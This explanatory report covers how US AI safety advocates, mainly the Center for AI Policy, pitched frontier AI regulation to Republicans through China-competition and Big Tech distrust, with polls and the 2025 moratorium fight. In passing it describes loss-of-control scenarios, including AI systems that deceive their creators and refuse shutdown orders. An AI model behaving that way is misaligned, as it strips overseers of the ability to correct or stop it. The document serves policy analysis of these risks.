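# Pitching AI risk to US conservatives through national security and distrust of Big Tech

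## The Center for AI Policy and its campaign in Congress

Since 2023, a handful of advocacy groups in Washington have asked Congress for binding safety rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. Republicans have held the White House and both chambers of Congress since January 2025, so no such law can pass without them. The groups have therefore looked for arguments that might appeal to conservative principles, and they rely mainly on two. The China argument is that AI safety rules help the United States compete with China. The Big Tech argument is that Americans cannot trust the largest technology companies to govern AI themselves.

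Both arguments stem from a worry about catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass harm. The harm could come from misuse, such as a terrorist getting an AI system's help with a bioweapon, or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. The term does not cover biased hiring software or faked videos. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), named the three dangers that worried his group most: bioweapons, "intelligence explosions" (AI systems improving themselves faster than people can follow) and "gradual disempowerment" (people handing work and decisions to machines until they have little say left).

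### Three Republican audiences

Advocates face at least three kinds of Republican. Tech-aligned deregulators think new rules would slow American companies down. They include Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and David Sacks, the investor whom President Trump chose as his AI and crypto adviser in December 2024. Populists, such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, distrust the technology companies and will consider regulating them. China hawks see AI as a strategic asset to guard from Beijing. They include Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan, who has chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

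These camps overlap. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, campaigned as a populist but has sounded like a deregulator on AI. An issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, *The AI Security era has begun*, quoted him calling the risks "overstated" or "difficult to avoid". It also carried a prediction by the policy analyst Anton Leicht that the technology right and Trump's wider base agreed on AI only because its effects on jobs were still hard to see. If Leicht is right, an argument that fails in a Republican office one year could succeed there the next.

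### Building a lobby

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Its founders wanted to start turning policy ideas into legislative text immediately and to tell policymakers openly that they were worried about human extinction. They chose a tax status, 501(c)(4), that lets a nonprofit campaign for particular laws and candidates. They focused on Congress because it can overrule companies and states, and because it seldom repeals its own laws. Presidential orders are less durable. Trump, for example, cancelled President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

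Most of the volunteers left soon after the first professional hires that winter. CAIP reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. By then it employed two people with Republican experience. Brian Waldrip, a lobbyist, had been legislative director to John Mica, a Republican congressman from Florida, and had worked on self-driving vehicles for the House transportation committee. Marc Ross, who ran communications, had advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign and the US-China Business Council. Critics of the AI safety movement call Republican hires of this kind a cover. CAIP also hired Kate Forscey, a lobbyist who had advised the California Democrat Anna Eshoo on technology.

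### How the pitch reached an office

Most of what is known about CAIP's methods comes from an appeal for donations that Green-Lowe published in May 2025, when the group had about a month of funding left. He therefore had a strong reason to present its work favorably.

CAIP campaigned mainly through 30-minute meetings with the staffers who handle AI for members and committees. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP met with most such staffers in the House and the Senate about once a quarter. He found that many had never heard that AI could endanger the public on a large scale. CAIP used the meetings to explain the risk and to offer introductions to technical experts, sympathetic companies and worried constituents.

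Green-Lowe's own total makes it hard to believe that CAIP met with every office in Congress each quarter. CAIP counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, or a little over 50 a quarter. Congress has 535 voting members and, by Green-Lowe's count, about 250 committees and subcommittees, so CAIP could have seen perhaps one office in ten every quarter. It may have met often with a core of important offices and once or never with the rest.

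CAIP met new staffers by holding happy hours and expert panels on subjects the staffers were already working on. Its briefings covered AI and education in September 2024, AI and music that November, and AI and cybersecurity in March 2025. The topic did not have to be catastrophic risk, because Green-Lowe thought that a close look at any part of AI tends to bring up its more threatening side.

On February 24, 2025, the Center for AI Policy held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building, where teams from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks. According to the center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025), visitors tried AI tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misreported where drones had deployed. The only member of Congress it listed as attending was Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Republican staffers may well have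 come too, but the event provides no evidence that the demonstrations persuaded Republican members.

Green-Lowe wanted the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) to publish op-eds mainly so that staffers would have seen its name before it asked for a meeting, though he expected an article to change a few minds. The headlines on its *CAIP work* page include versions of both conservative arguments. "The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety", from November 2024, draws on national security, and an October 2024 piece about OpenAI head Sam Altman's "Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power" draws on distrust of Big Tech. When Trump picked Sacks, CAIP said it looked forward to working with him.

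Staffers asked what other groups thought of CAIP's proposals, because an office rarely wants to back a bill that has no chance, and a bill's chances depend on who else supports it. CAIP therefore cultivated trade associations, record companies and open-source developers. It also built a network of student groups at 25 colleges so that it could claim to represent a constituency. Green-Lowe wrote that CAIP lost credibility in earlier periods when nobody on staff did this work.

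### Audits instead of a pause

CAIP's central product was a model bill that a congressional office could adopt in whole or in part. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) announced the first version, which centred on a new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The bill provided for advanced AI permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection and emergency powers.

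A year later, with Republicans in charge, CAIP rewrote its proposal. Green-Lowe called the result a "more Republican-friendly scheme" that relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Under the Responsible AI Act, which the Center for AI Policy (2025) released that April, a company that spent at least $1 billion training a general-purpose system would first hire an independent auditor to certify that its safeguards against catastrophe were adequate. A federal office would then review the audit and could demand more safeguards before granting a permit to deploy the system. Companies below the spending threshold and makers of narrow AI tools would be exempt.

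The rewritten bill moved testing out of government but kept the government's veto. Republicans who disliked new agencies could still object to the one in the bill, now named the Frontier AI Administration. The bill also included rules on data-centre security, reports on large chip sales and a right for groups to sue over AI disasters that had cost them $1 billion or more. Green-Lowe kept the veto because auditors have far more leverage when their objections might block a launch. Some developers already let outside evaluators examine their systems, but they can restrict access or rush the work because no law requires them to submit to an audit.

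Others have since brought the idea of private auditors back to Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire federally licensed verifiers, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a June 2026 draft bill relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto. Such a veto is the part of CAIP's design most likely to put off supporters of deregulation.

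Green-Lowe conceded that a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably protect the public better than mandatory security audits if governments could enforce it. But when CAIP raised a ban or a pause with staffers, it got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When it raised audits, staffers asked it back, brought in senior colleagues and invited its edits. Green-Lowe also told supporters of a pause that the bill would help them, because it would give the government a record of who owns the chips and data centres, and the staff to act on it. An opponent of regulation who read that passage could reasonably conclude that audits were a first step toward something bigger. Green-Lowe thought the government should be able to halt development, whether or not it ever did so.

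The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) had misgivings about the word "security." In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), CAIP warned that the word implies an enemy, so a policy built on it can overlook systems that fail without being attacked. CAIP compared focusing only on misuse to vetting an airliner's pilot and ignoring the aircraft.

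In *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), its advice to the White House on Trump's AI Action Plan, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) made "national security audits" its first priority. It still warned bluntly about loss of control, describing AI systems that deceive their creators and refuse orders to shut down, and a possible breakdown that could kill millions. It also made requests that a China hawk could support without any view on rogue AI, including more agents to enforce export controls on chips and better protection against drones. CAIP answered the objection that audits would hand the lead to China by arguing that the bill's security rules would slow the leak of American technology.

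### What the campaign produced

By May 2025, in addition to the 406 meetings, CAIP had held 20 events, published 122 blog posts and 14 research papers, and counted 46 appearances in mainstream media. These figures measure output rather than results. Outside sources confirm the general picture but not the totals. Fortune (2025), for instance, quoted Green-Lowe on planned cuts at the federal AI Safety Institute, under the subheading "A gift to China".

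Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, found that CAIP reported spending $77,591 in its lobbying disclosures for the first quarter of 2025, about a fifth of one quarter's share of a $1.6 million annual budget. By Green-Lowe's figures, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024. In nearly all its filings, CAIP gave its purpose as mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI, so anyone who read them could see the motive behind its security language.

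Outcomes are much harder to establish. Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices had accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills, for example to strengthen a safety office or protect its officials' financial independence. He called the members senior but withheld their names, citing Washington custom, so outsiders cannot check the claim or learn whether any of the three was a Republican. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to vet their customers.

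The best-documented Republican case is Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey. In October 2024 the Center for AI Policy (2024) endorsed him and Caroline Gleich, a Democrat running for the Senate in Utah, based on their answers to its questionnaire. Six weeks later Kean wrote to the heads of major AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe thought the letter echoed the questionnaire. The announcement from Kean's office, *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024), presents the letter as a response to a Google employee's alleged leak of secrets to Chinese firms, a hacker's entry into OpenAI's systems and Chinese use of Meta's open models. It mentions neither CAIP nor loss of control. Kean had already called for minimum cybersecurity standards against Chinese theft in his questionnaire answers, so CAIP may have prompted the timing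 or some of the wording, but the concern looks like his own, and a China hawk would have held it without CAIP's pitch.

None of the bills CAIP edited became law. Green-Lowe blamed an unusually unproductive Congress, which is a fair but partial explanation. He also described two long congressional reports on AI in which the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in footnotes dismissing the risk. He defended CAIP's work as preparation for a crisis. He argued that alarmed members of Congress had wanted to act in spring 2023, but the movement had neither a bill nor connections to offer them, and that CAIP existed to prevent this from happening again. The strategy is coherent, but nobody can test it before a crisis comes.

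### The money runs out

CAIP did not last long enough to find out. Green-Lowe says that in 2024 donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. In 2025 CAIP's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, all important funders of AI safety work, turned it down, as did several others. In May it had about $150,000 in cash and costs of $133,000 a month.

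Green-Lowe reported that the funders offered no specific criticism. He said some preferred other projects, some had lost faith in politics as a route to AI safety, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor choice for funding. A government-relations professional who commented on his appeal suspected that press coverage tying advocacy groups to their donors had scared donors off. Another commenter tentatively suggested that big funders' investments in AI companies were a factor. Jaan Tallinn is an exception, since he invested early in Anthropic and had funded CAIP.

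CAIP's own mistakes probably also mattered. It hired fast and put some people in jobs that did not suit them, it had too little technical expertise, and two founding members left early amid disagreement over direction. Funders also set a high bar for advocacy because a clumsy campaign can turn an issue partisan or entrench a bad law, while a weak research paper only wastes money. Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed. But nobody involved has blamed the collapse on Republicans rejecting the message, so it is weak evidence about whether the message works.

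CAIP still reported $74,165 of lobbying for the second quarter of 2025, according to a later Legis1 summary, and published a paper on AI whistleblowers on June 19. It shut down later that year. Other organisations have carried versions of the pitch since:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, is a broad AI policy group whose president, Brad Carson, wants mandatory testing and opposes preemption, a federal law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.
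- The AI Policy Network lobbies Congress on the national security risks of superintelligence, with the former Defense Department official Mark Beall in the lead.
- The Alliance for Secure AI, under the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, takes the case for safeguards to the public and the press.
- AE Studio is a software company that does research on AI alignment and argues for more of it in conservative terms.
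- Humans First addresses populist conservatives.
- Public First Action spends money on elections to help candidates who favour AI safety rules, and *The Influence Machine* traces part of its funding to $20 million from Anthropic.

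## The national security argument: China and loss of control

Advocates of regulating frontier AI use the China argument to answer a common objection, that regulation would weaken the United States while China pushed ahead. They say safety rules would also make American AI harder to steal, which would lengthen the American lead. They add that an AI system outside anyone's control would threaten the country as much as a Chinese one.

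### Slowing the theft of American AI

Green-Lowe made the claim about theft to defend CAIP's security rules for data centres, which would also make operators check who their customers are. A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, so a thief who copies it gets the result of a billion-dollar training run for almost nothing. The customer checks would make it harder for a Chinese company to rent American computing power through a front. Green-Lowe argued that much of China's progress comes from reverse engineering and following America's lead, so slowing the flow of technology would more than make up for the time American companies lost to audits.

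He did not estimate how long the rules would delay American developers or China, and his claim depends on both figures. Suppose an audit delays an American developer by three weeks. The United States would gain five weeks on China if the security rules set China back by eight, but lose one if they set it back by only two. Better data-centre security also would not stop Chinese engineers from learning from published papers, from American models that anyone can use online and from their own research.

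Congress could also pass the security rules, which produce the gain, without the audits, which cause the delay. A China hawk who believes everything Green-Lowe wrote about theft could vote for well-guarded data centres and still leave American companies free to release whatever they like. To persuade that person to support audits, advocates have to argue that the AI is dangerous even if nobody steals it.

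### Loss of control as a threat to sovereignty

AE Studio, a software company that researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), tried to explain that danger in terms hawks would recognise. In *Making a conservative case for alignment*, published in November 2024, it argued that an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, would threaten American sovereignty just as much as a Chinese-built one. Hawks fear Chinese AI because it could give decisions about American life to a power that Americans can neither vote out nor overrule. An AI that ignored its operators would do the same, even if an American company had built it.

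A hawk may accept this comparison of how bad the two outcomes would be and still think Chinese domination far more likely, because China has a government, an army and known ambitions, while no AI system has ever taken power from a country. Advocates therefore need to explain, in some technical detail, why loss of control is a realistic prospect.

AE Studio arranged its meetings accordingly. In the months before the 2024 election, it spoke to representatives of the House AI task force, senior congressional staffers and think-tank researchers. It began by explaining how little researchers understand about what happens inside a model, and how predictably models improve as companies spend more on training them. It then covered security holes at the leading labs and Chinese theft of their work. Unlike CAIP, which came with a bill, AE Studio held back its own proposals until the people in the room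 had taken this in. It found that they then began to suggest remedies themselves, such as more money for the federal AI Safety Institute or Pentagon planning for AGI.

This is the advocates' own report of how well they did. AE Studio didn't name any offices, say how many meetings it held or cite any bill that resulted, and it described itself as new to policy. It also had an interest in what it recommended. When lawmakers asked how to solve the problem, it proposed a research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project into neglected approaches to alignment, which is the work AE Studio does. The company acknowledged this in a footnote and said it had at first been reluctant to promote its own field.

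The company's advice on messengers is easier to trust because it reflects badly on its own side. It had surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists (members of a movement that funds much AI safety work) and found that more than 98% did not call themselves conservative. It wanted more genuine conservatives to argue for AI safety, and warned others not to pretend to be conservative.

AE Studio was also asking for much less than CAIP. It wanted research money, and it assured conservatives that alignment did not require slowing down. It expected a Republican government to reject any safety method that made AI less capable, so it hoped for methods with "negative alignment taxes", which make a system both safer and more useful. Companies would have good commercial reasons to adopt such methods without a law. But if safety turns out to slow development or reduce performance, a staffer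 who has heard that it does neither has little reason to support mandatory audits. The meetings are some evidence that Republican offices will listen to warnings about loss of control, but they did not test whether those offices would accept binding rules because of them.

### Would testing lose the race?

CAIP did want binding rules, so Green-Lowe had to deal with the race directly. People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Green-Lowe denied that AI fits this pattern. If either country builds a misaligned superintelligence, he argued, the system will pursue goals of its own and both countries lose, so neither gains by cheating on safety. He then weighed three propositions:

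- **A:** China is rational enough to avoid building misaligned superintelligence, whatever the United States does.
- **B:** Reckless development, without adequate safeguards, nevertheless produces an aligned AI that adopts its creators' values.
- **C:** China is so close behind that a three-week delay for testing would let it overtake the United States.

If A is true, it is in America's own interest to be careful too. Skipping the tests makes sense only if B and C are both true, because the winner of the race gets a catastrophe if B is false, and the United States can run the tests and still win if C is false. Green-Lowe thought there was a moderate chance that A was true and a very small chance that B and C were both true.

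He gave no numbers, but invented ones can show how the argument works. In this example, A has a 30% chance and B a 10% chance. If China is equally likely to be any distance behind, up to a year, a three-week delay would use up the whole lead in 3 cases out of 52, so C has a chance of about 6%. If B and C are independent, the chance of both is about 0.6%, which makes A about fifty times as likely.

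That comparison leaves out the stakes. Even if China is careful, three weeks of testing might find nothing, or the American system might have been safe anyway. Suppose testing prevents a disaster in one out of twenty cases where A holds. The 30% chance of A then becomes a 1.5% chance that testing prevents a disaster, still more than double the 0.6% chance that testing loses the race. So even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as the disaster should want the tests. If testing prevents a disaster in only one out of a hundred such cases, the chance falls to 0.3%, and that person should prefer to skip them.

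The length of the delay matters just as much. Under the same assumptions, a six-month delay would use up the American lead in half of cases and raise the chance of B and C together to 5%. Longer testing would presumably catch more flaws, but it would have to catch a lot more to offset the added risk. Three weeks may also be too low an estimate for CAIP's own scheme, because a federal office could demand further safeguards after the audit.

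The comparison also leaves out a China that is careless and close behind. With A at 30%, China is careless in the other 70% of cases. If careless development also leads to misaligned AI, an American audit cannot stop a Chinese lab from causing the catastrophe. Green-Lowe's answer was binding international agreements, which CAIP supported and which he expected to be easier to negotiate once the United States had shown that it took safety seriously. AE Studio saw some hope in Beijing, noting that Henry Kissinger had gone there to warn Xi Jinping about uncontrolled AI and that Xi has said AI must remain controllable. It also advised some skepticism about such statements.

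The conclusion depends mostly on B. An engineer who thinks today's training methods mostly succeed might put B at 80%. The chance of B and C together is then nearly 5% even with a three-week delay, testing would prevent fewer disasters, and the usual argument for racing applies again. Much of the apparent disagreement about China is therefore about how hard it is to align an AI.

### The case against hawkish framing

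Some people who worry about catastrophic risk think advocates should not use hawkish framing at all. They fear that presenting AI policy chiefly as a contest with China that the United States must win encourages the race it warns about. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), disputes the claim that the two countries are in a decisive race to superintelligence and warns that such talk could help start one. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a country that sees its rival about to build it has a motive to attack first, and both countries have a motive to cut corners on keeping it under control.

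Advocates can reply that they did not invent the race. Trump has declared that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and a lobbyist who refuses to discuss the race leaves the subject to people who want no rules. That is a fair defence of Green-Lowe, who argued that nobody wins a race to misaligned AI. It is a weaker defence of AE Studio, which promised "lasting technological dominance" to whoever solved alignment first, because that promise would give Chinese officials who read it a reason to hurry.

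Opponents of regulation also cite the race with China, and their argument is simpler. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, told Raw Story that September, "I don't think you need to slow down, because China's not slowing down" (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026). Trump has opposed a slowdown on the same grounds. The race can also be used to justify a wide range of other policies. Khawam, a commentator quoted in a story carried by ArcaMax, accepted that the competition was real but said that people used it "to unlock" other things, including preemption, faster construction and export controls. The same story describes a lawmaker invoking China at a hearing on broadband permits.

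One reply is that advocates need an answer because the objection will come up anyway. Democrats have given the same answer. Axios (2025) reported in June that Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut had called the industry's version of the race a "fraud" and argued that the United States needed regulation to beat China.

In the same remarks, Budd also said that companies should focus their engineering effort on safety. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from his Senate office, reports that he wrote to the White House in June to ask that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, resume publishing its evaluations of frontier models. He presented this as a way to keep America's competitive edge. Yet Budd also chairs a Senate subcommittee on competitiveness, where he opened a hearing by linking the contest with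 China to a need to avoid "needless overregulation", in the words of the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Enables Americans to Make the Best and Most of Themselves*. The China argument can evidently lead a Republican senator to support government testing, but nothing in Budd's letter or remarks commits him to requiring companies to pass a test.

A third criticism is that hawkish framing produces measures against China and leaves American labs alone. Two events in November 2026 support it. A federal rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The next day, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the chairs wanted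 to bar those models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives. A hawk could support all of these measures without supporting a testing requirement for American developers.

In 2025 Green-Lowe had complained that most AI legislation in Congress dealt with voluntary standards, subsidies or export controls that did not apply to American developers. One exception was a bill on the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, which Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King introduced in December 2024. By his account, it made no provision for misaligned AI, the risk that worried him.

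Defenders of chip controls can argue that the controls are worth having on their own because a longer American lead leaves more time for testing. This argument holds only if someone uses that time for testing, and a company with no legal duty to test may use it to build the next model instead.

Critics also say that hawkish framing makes an agreement with Beijing harder to reach, because a government that has promised its voters victory will struggle to persuade them to accept a compromise. AE Studio took the opposite view, citing the "Pottinger Paradox", the idea that authoritarian leaders respond better to strength than to accommodation. It argued that the United States should lead in both capability and safety and negotiate from that position.

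After talks with Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but offered no details, while China's account called for AI to stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this. The leaders discussed control of AI despite two years of talk about dominance, and in the same month that the new chip rule took effect. But the talks have yet to produce terms that either country could check, and mutual suspicion would do the most damage when the two countries try to settle such terms.

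### Safety or beating China: the polls

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between AI safety and speed, and the results depend a good deal on how plainly the trade-off is stated in the question. The toughest test for the China argument is a poll reported in May 2026 in Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*. Respondents chose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identified with his MAGA movement split evenly, at 42% each. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. Only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI.

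A December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters got a more lopsided result with a gentler question, which let respondents choose caution without accepting that the country would fall behind (Fox News, 2025). Asked what the top priority of American AI policy should be, 80% chose "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" and 19% chose rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported majorities for caution "across the board", with Republicans keener on speed than Democrats, but gave no Republican percentage. Since Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 41% of the sample and only 19% of the sample chose speed, at most about 46% of that group can have chosen it.

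Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. Most wanted stricter rules even if that might cede the lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it, though Swartz gave no figures for them. In March 2025 the company had found that majorities in every party supported stricter rules even if they might make American companies less competitive globally. The same voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, which suggests that many people want both stricter rules and an American lead, and choose between them only when a pollster asks them to.

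Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for mandatory testing, paid for a May 2026 poll of 750 Republican voters (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). In the poll, 83% were concerned that adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI, and 77% supported a plan for the government to test advanced systems for national security risks before release. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* also reports that 89% agreed with Trump that there should be some safeguards against uncontrolled AI agents undermining the economy, and that 77% liked the idea of Trump negotiating AI rules with China.

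These strong figures may partly reflect loyalty to Trump, because the questions on testing, safeguards and negotiation all invoked him. None of those questions asked respondents to give anything up. By September Trump was dismissing fears about AI as a "hoax", according to Fox News' *AI safety scare sparks Cap Hill fight over guardrails* (2026). A poll that quoted him then might have had different results. The result on China looks especially fragile. Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in a Fox News poll taken a week after the Republican survey, about 6 in 10 Republicans preferred that the United States act independently on AI regulation instead of coordinating with other countries. A Republican can consistently want Trump to strike a deal with Xi and dislike international coordination in general, but an advocate who wants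 a treaty should not assume that the 77% would support one.

When pollsters ask about each goal separately, keeping control of AI matters to more people than competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Republicans care more than Democrats about US leadership in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

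Pew also found that only 17% of the Republican group thought the United States was more advanced than China, while 30% thought China was. Green-Lowe's argument about theft depends on the United States having a lead worth guarding, but most Republican voters do not believe it has one. Voters who think the country is already behind may worry that "three extra weeks of testing" would put it further behind.

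## The argument from distrust of Big Tech

Advocates who use the Big Tech argument start from a grievance that many conservatives already hold, that large technology companies silenced them online and harmed their children. They argue that similar companies are now building far more powerful systems under almost no federal rules, so Congress should hold them accountable before something worse happens. Advocates can make this argument without persuading anyone that the United States is ahead of China.

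Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI set out these steps in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, a June 2025 op-ed in Townhall. He cited online censorship and "collusion with the Biden administration" as reasons not to give Google, Meta and OpenAI a "blank check". Amy Kremer, a Tea Party organiser who chairs the campaign group Humans First, made the argument in one sentence of a press release, saying that the "same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now wanted an "unfettered ability" to develop dangerous AI. The Washington Examiner quoted her in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

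Kremer is only partly right that the companies are the same. Google and Meta suspended Trump's accounts in 2021 and now build frontier AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic ran no social networks at the time. Distrust also gives people a reason to regulate the companies, but it doesn't determine which dangers the rules should address. For example, a parent who is angry about chatbots may want only age checks and a right to sue.

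Senator Josh Hawley makes his case mainly with children, jobs and electricity bills. In an interview for Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), he said that talking to parents whose children were harmed after using chatbots had convinced him that Congress must act. His bills would limit minors' access to chatbots, make companies disclose layoffs caused by AI, stop them from training models on copyrighted works and restrict AI collaboration with China. A senator could vote for all of these bills without believing in catastrophic risk, which makes them easier to win support for but less useful to a group like CAIP.

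Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who does believe in the risk, also emphasized more familiar worries. He opened his talk at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025 with human extinction, but remarked that people often seem oddly untroubled by it. He spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion even if everyone survived. He warned that AI tutors would teach children the values of secular Bay Area progressives. He also said that once machines had taken every job, families would live on welfare funded by taxes on AI companies, and he asked for how many generations the companies would keep paying. This concern is close to Green-Lowe's worry about gradual disempowerment.

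Miller called for a worldwide halt to superintelligence and a campaign to shame anyone building it. He grouped technology investors with Rationalists, a community that has itself long worried about AI, and described them all as believers in a machine god. When he posted the text online for people interested in AI safety, one reader objected that it was manipulative to talk as if he shared his audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering if he did not. Miller replied that he had been an atheist for decades, was now agnostic and did not oppose modest genetic screening. He said he opposed the wish to replace humanity with machines, and that atheists in AI safety had been too scornful of religion to reach believers. Miller is a conservative himself, so AE Studio's advice to send real conservatives does not settle the dispute.

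Many religious conservatives had their own objections. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf quotes Steinhauser, who traces much of the right's unease to the belief that God made people in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

### The 2025 moratorium fight

In 2025, a proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years tested Republican distrust of the industry. The House passed it in May as part of Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Opposition grew only after the vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill, said she had not known about the provision and would have voted no because it was a "violation of state rights".

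Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove the moratorium. She told Woolf that Texas had just passed a law to protect children from AI, that the moratorium would undo that law, and that the legislature could not respond for two years. She still wanted Texas to regulate with a light touch. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they supported Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but would not give up their states' power to protect citizens.

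A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general also objected, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*. Hawley told The Dispatch that he feared for the jobs of accountants, lawyers, factory workers and truck drivers.

Supporters of the moratorium cited China as a reason for it. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina pointed out that China does not regulate AI province by province, and said a patchwork of American state laws would put "water in our gas tank".

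Republicans could pass the budget bill without Democratic votes, so a few Republican defectors could defeat the moratorium. Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin opposed it. Ted Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that cut the ban to five years and added limited exemptions. Woolf reports that the compromise collapsed after Steve Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1, with only Tillis voting against it.

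The margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that by then everyone had realised "the votes weren't there", so supporters had little to gain by holding out. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and soon afterwards told reporters that it would "absolutely" come back.

Of the objectors, Paxton talked about children, Greene and the governors about the powers of the states, and Hawley about jobs. None of them cited catastrophic risk in the statements that Woolf and The Dispatch collected. A Republican who wants Washington to leave the states alone might well oppose a federal AI agency too. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, told The Dispatch that he saw little Republican appetite for "any guardrails."

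Even so, Republicans defied the technology industry over a provision in their own president's main bill, and Beall could not recall a recent defeat like it. Bannon's role suggests that populists can wreck a deal by pressuring a single senator. But advocates of mandatory audits need to pass a law, which takes more allies than blocking one.

### When the companies ask for rules

People who think technology companies are greedy and dishonest may also doubt the companies' warnings about AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying it was building something that could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies backed him.

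Cruz told Raw Story that this looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted the government to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott of Florida recalled businesses asking him for regulation when he was governor, which he took to mean "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell. David Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

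All of them suspected the companies of seeking profit or advantage, and Cruz and Scott were describing regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. After Amodei published a plan for legislation in November, Sacks explained how such capture might work. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists the plan's main proposals: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, a government power to block training or releases, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. Sacks called these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

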